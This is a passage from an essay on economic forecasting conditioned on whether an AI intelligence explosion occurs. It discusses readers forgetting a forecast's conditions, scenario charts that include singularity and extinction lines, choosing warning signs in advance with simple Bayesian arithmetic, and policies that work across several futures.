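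The chance of a radical outcome matters for weaker projects. A barrier that would prevent only $1.2 billion of damage is worth building if an ordinary future is certain. If that future is only 70% likely, the barrier's average benefit falls to $840 million, which is less than it costs. The city should therefore set a higher bar for projects whose benefits come late than for those that pay for themselves within a few years, when an intelligence explosion is less likely to have begun.

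### When people forget the condition

The main objection to conditional forecasts is that readers forget the condition. An official copies "2.1 times" into a spreadsheet and leaves out "if there is no intelligence explosion". Two years later, a transport plan cites the spreadsheet, and the people who approve the plan act as though ordinary growth were certain because they have never seen the condition.

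Forecasters can also forget that an incremental forecast assumes no radical outcome. In 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel published predictions for 2050 in *Futurists have their heads in the clouds*, on The Intrinsic Perspective. He advised readers to "be an incrementalist" and extend trends that had already begun. Slime Mold Time Mold adopted his method in *Predictions for 2050* (2022), mentioning that strong AI might be possible by 2050 but setting it aside as "a topic for another time". The same post predicted that in 2050 it would still be hard for many image classifiers to tell a dragonfly from a bus.

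Commercial AI systems could describe photographs in detail by 2023. Forecasters could have predicted this without predicting an intelligence explosion, since image recognition had been improving quickly for a decade. They seem to have gone from assuming there would be no strong AI to assuming that AI would hardly improve.

Hoel also extended trends and did much better. He expected a few large companies to run conversational AI systems that cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and he thought automation would hurt programmers and lawyers more than plumbers. Forecasters therefore go wrong by excluding an extreme outcome and then, without noticing, also excluding large but ordinary changes that fall short of it, not by extending trends.

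Other bloggers made their own predictions, and Hoel collected his favourites in The Intrinsic Perspective's *The 2050 Project*. He noted that almost none of them predicted a full dystopia. One contributor joked that AI's most significant effect on society would be to book his children's family holiday in Marrakech. The collection describes many possible ordinary futures but gives readers very little information about how likely the future is to be ordinary.

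### Keeping the condition attached

Forecasters can state the condition where it is hard to miss. *Looking ahead to 2050* (steven0461, 2022), an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, states it in the subtitle, "Charting scenarios without transformative AI", so anyone who cites the essay by its full name will repeat the condition too.

A conditional forecast is much more useful if it includes the probability that its condition will hold. A forecaster might write that output will roughly double by 2050 if there is no radical break, and that she thinks there is a 60% to 90% chance of no such break. Nobody can defend such a range precisely, but readers can use it to discount her stated confidence. Without it, some readers will assume the condition is certain to hold, and others that she has no idea whether it will.

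### Drawing the extremes separately

Another remedy is to publish several scenarios side by side. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plots American output per person from 1870 to 2024, then several scenarios to 2050. One continues the historical growth rate of 1.9% a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade because of AI, which would make people about 3% richer. The last two are a "benign" singularity, in which output shoots upwards, and human extinction, in which it falls to zero.

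This is a rare official example that includes both extremes. Wynne and Derr said there was little evidence for giving much weight to either, but many readers noticed the dramatic lines first. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* mentions human extinction and infinite wealth in its headline before it gets to the small rise in productivity. One headline is weak evidence about readers in general, but it suggests that scenarios can create the opposite problem from conditional forecasts by making unlikely outcomes more memorable than likely ones.

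Richey complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that no model lay behind the two extreme lines. He is right, and the researchers called the lines hypothetical. A model would have made them look more scientific without making them much more reliable, since its results would depend on the same unknown returns to research and bottlenecks. The chart's more serious weakness is that it gives no probabilities. One reader could take "little weight" to mean 5% and another could take it to mean one in a million, and those readers should plan differently.

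Korinek and colleagues also decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, and all three scenarios end with a richer country. They acknowledge that their model leaves out catastrophic risks. Someone who relied on the model alone could prepare for mass unemployment and high growth but would have no reason to think about loss of control. A set of scenarios meant to cover radical outcomes needs at least one good outcome and one catastrophic one.

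### Choosing the warning signs in advance

A forecaster can also say what evidence would make her replace the forecast. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs comes close to this by identifying where optimists, pessimists and sceptics disagree and naming indicators that would help policymakers tell who is right.

A sign is good evidence of an explosion if people are much more likely to see it when one has begun than when one hasn't. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that an explosion is under way, and a sign would appear 60% of the time if it were and 10% of the time otherwise. If she sees the sign, her probability should rise to 60%. But if other causes would produce the same sign 30% of the time without an explosion, it should rise only to 33%.

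For this reason, economic statistics are poor early signs of a radical outcome. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which of their scenarios is happening, but that other economic shocks could obscure the early signals. In their model, the scenarios hardly diverge before 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on jobs so far fit both a future where AI never matters much and an extreme scenario that has only just begun. Evidence from inside AI companies should arrive earlier, if the companies publish it.

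The forecaster should choose her signs before she sees the data. Otherwise she can always find a reason to call each surprise temporary.

### Decisions that work in more than one future

The last remedy is to rely less on the forecast. Bostrom recommends flexible plans and policies that would work in many different circumstances, and the Carnegie paper offers guidance of this kind on AI and jobs. For example, a government might improve its unemployment insurance, which would help people in an ordinary recession as well as in a sudden wave of automation.

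Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, went further and argued that preparing for the future doesn't require accurate prediction. They thought a society instead needs knowledge, close attention to the present, the ability to learn from experience and healthy institutions. Bostrom replied that each of these depends on prediction. People can learn from experience only if the future will resemble the past in the relevant ways, and they can't tell which institutions will be resilient without some idea of what those institutions will face. His reply is convincing, and it also applies to robust policies, because knowing that a policy works in several futures requires predicting what it would do in each.

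Some policies can't suit every outcome, so Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* varies its proposals according to how much unemployment AI causes. In milder cases, governments would give workers temporary support while they found new jobs. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, governments would have to replace the incomes of a large share of the workforce over the long term and find new taxes to pay for it. Anthropic says it is less certain what to do in that case.

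Planning separately for each case avoids spending heavily on an emergency that may never happen. But it works only if officials recognise the emergency in time, and a new tax system can take years to design and pass. If the first clear sign comes a year before mass unemployment, a government that has already drafted the law will be much better prepared than one that has only agreed to watch the statistics.
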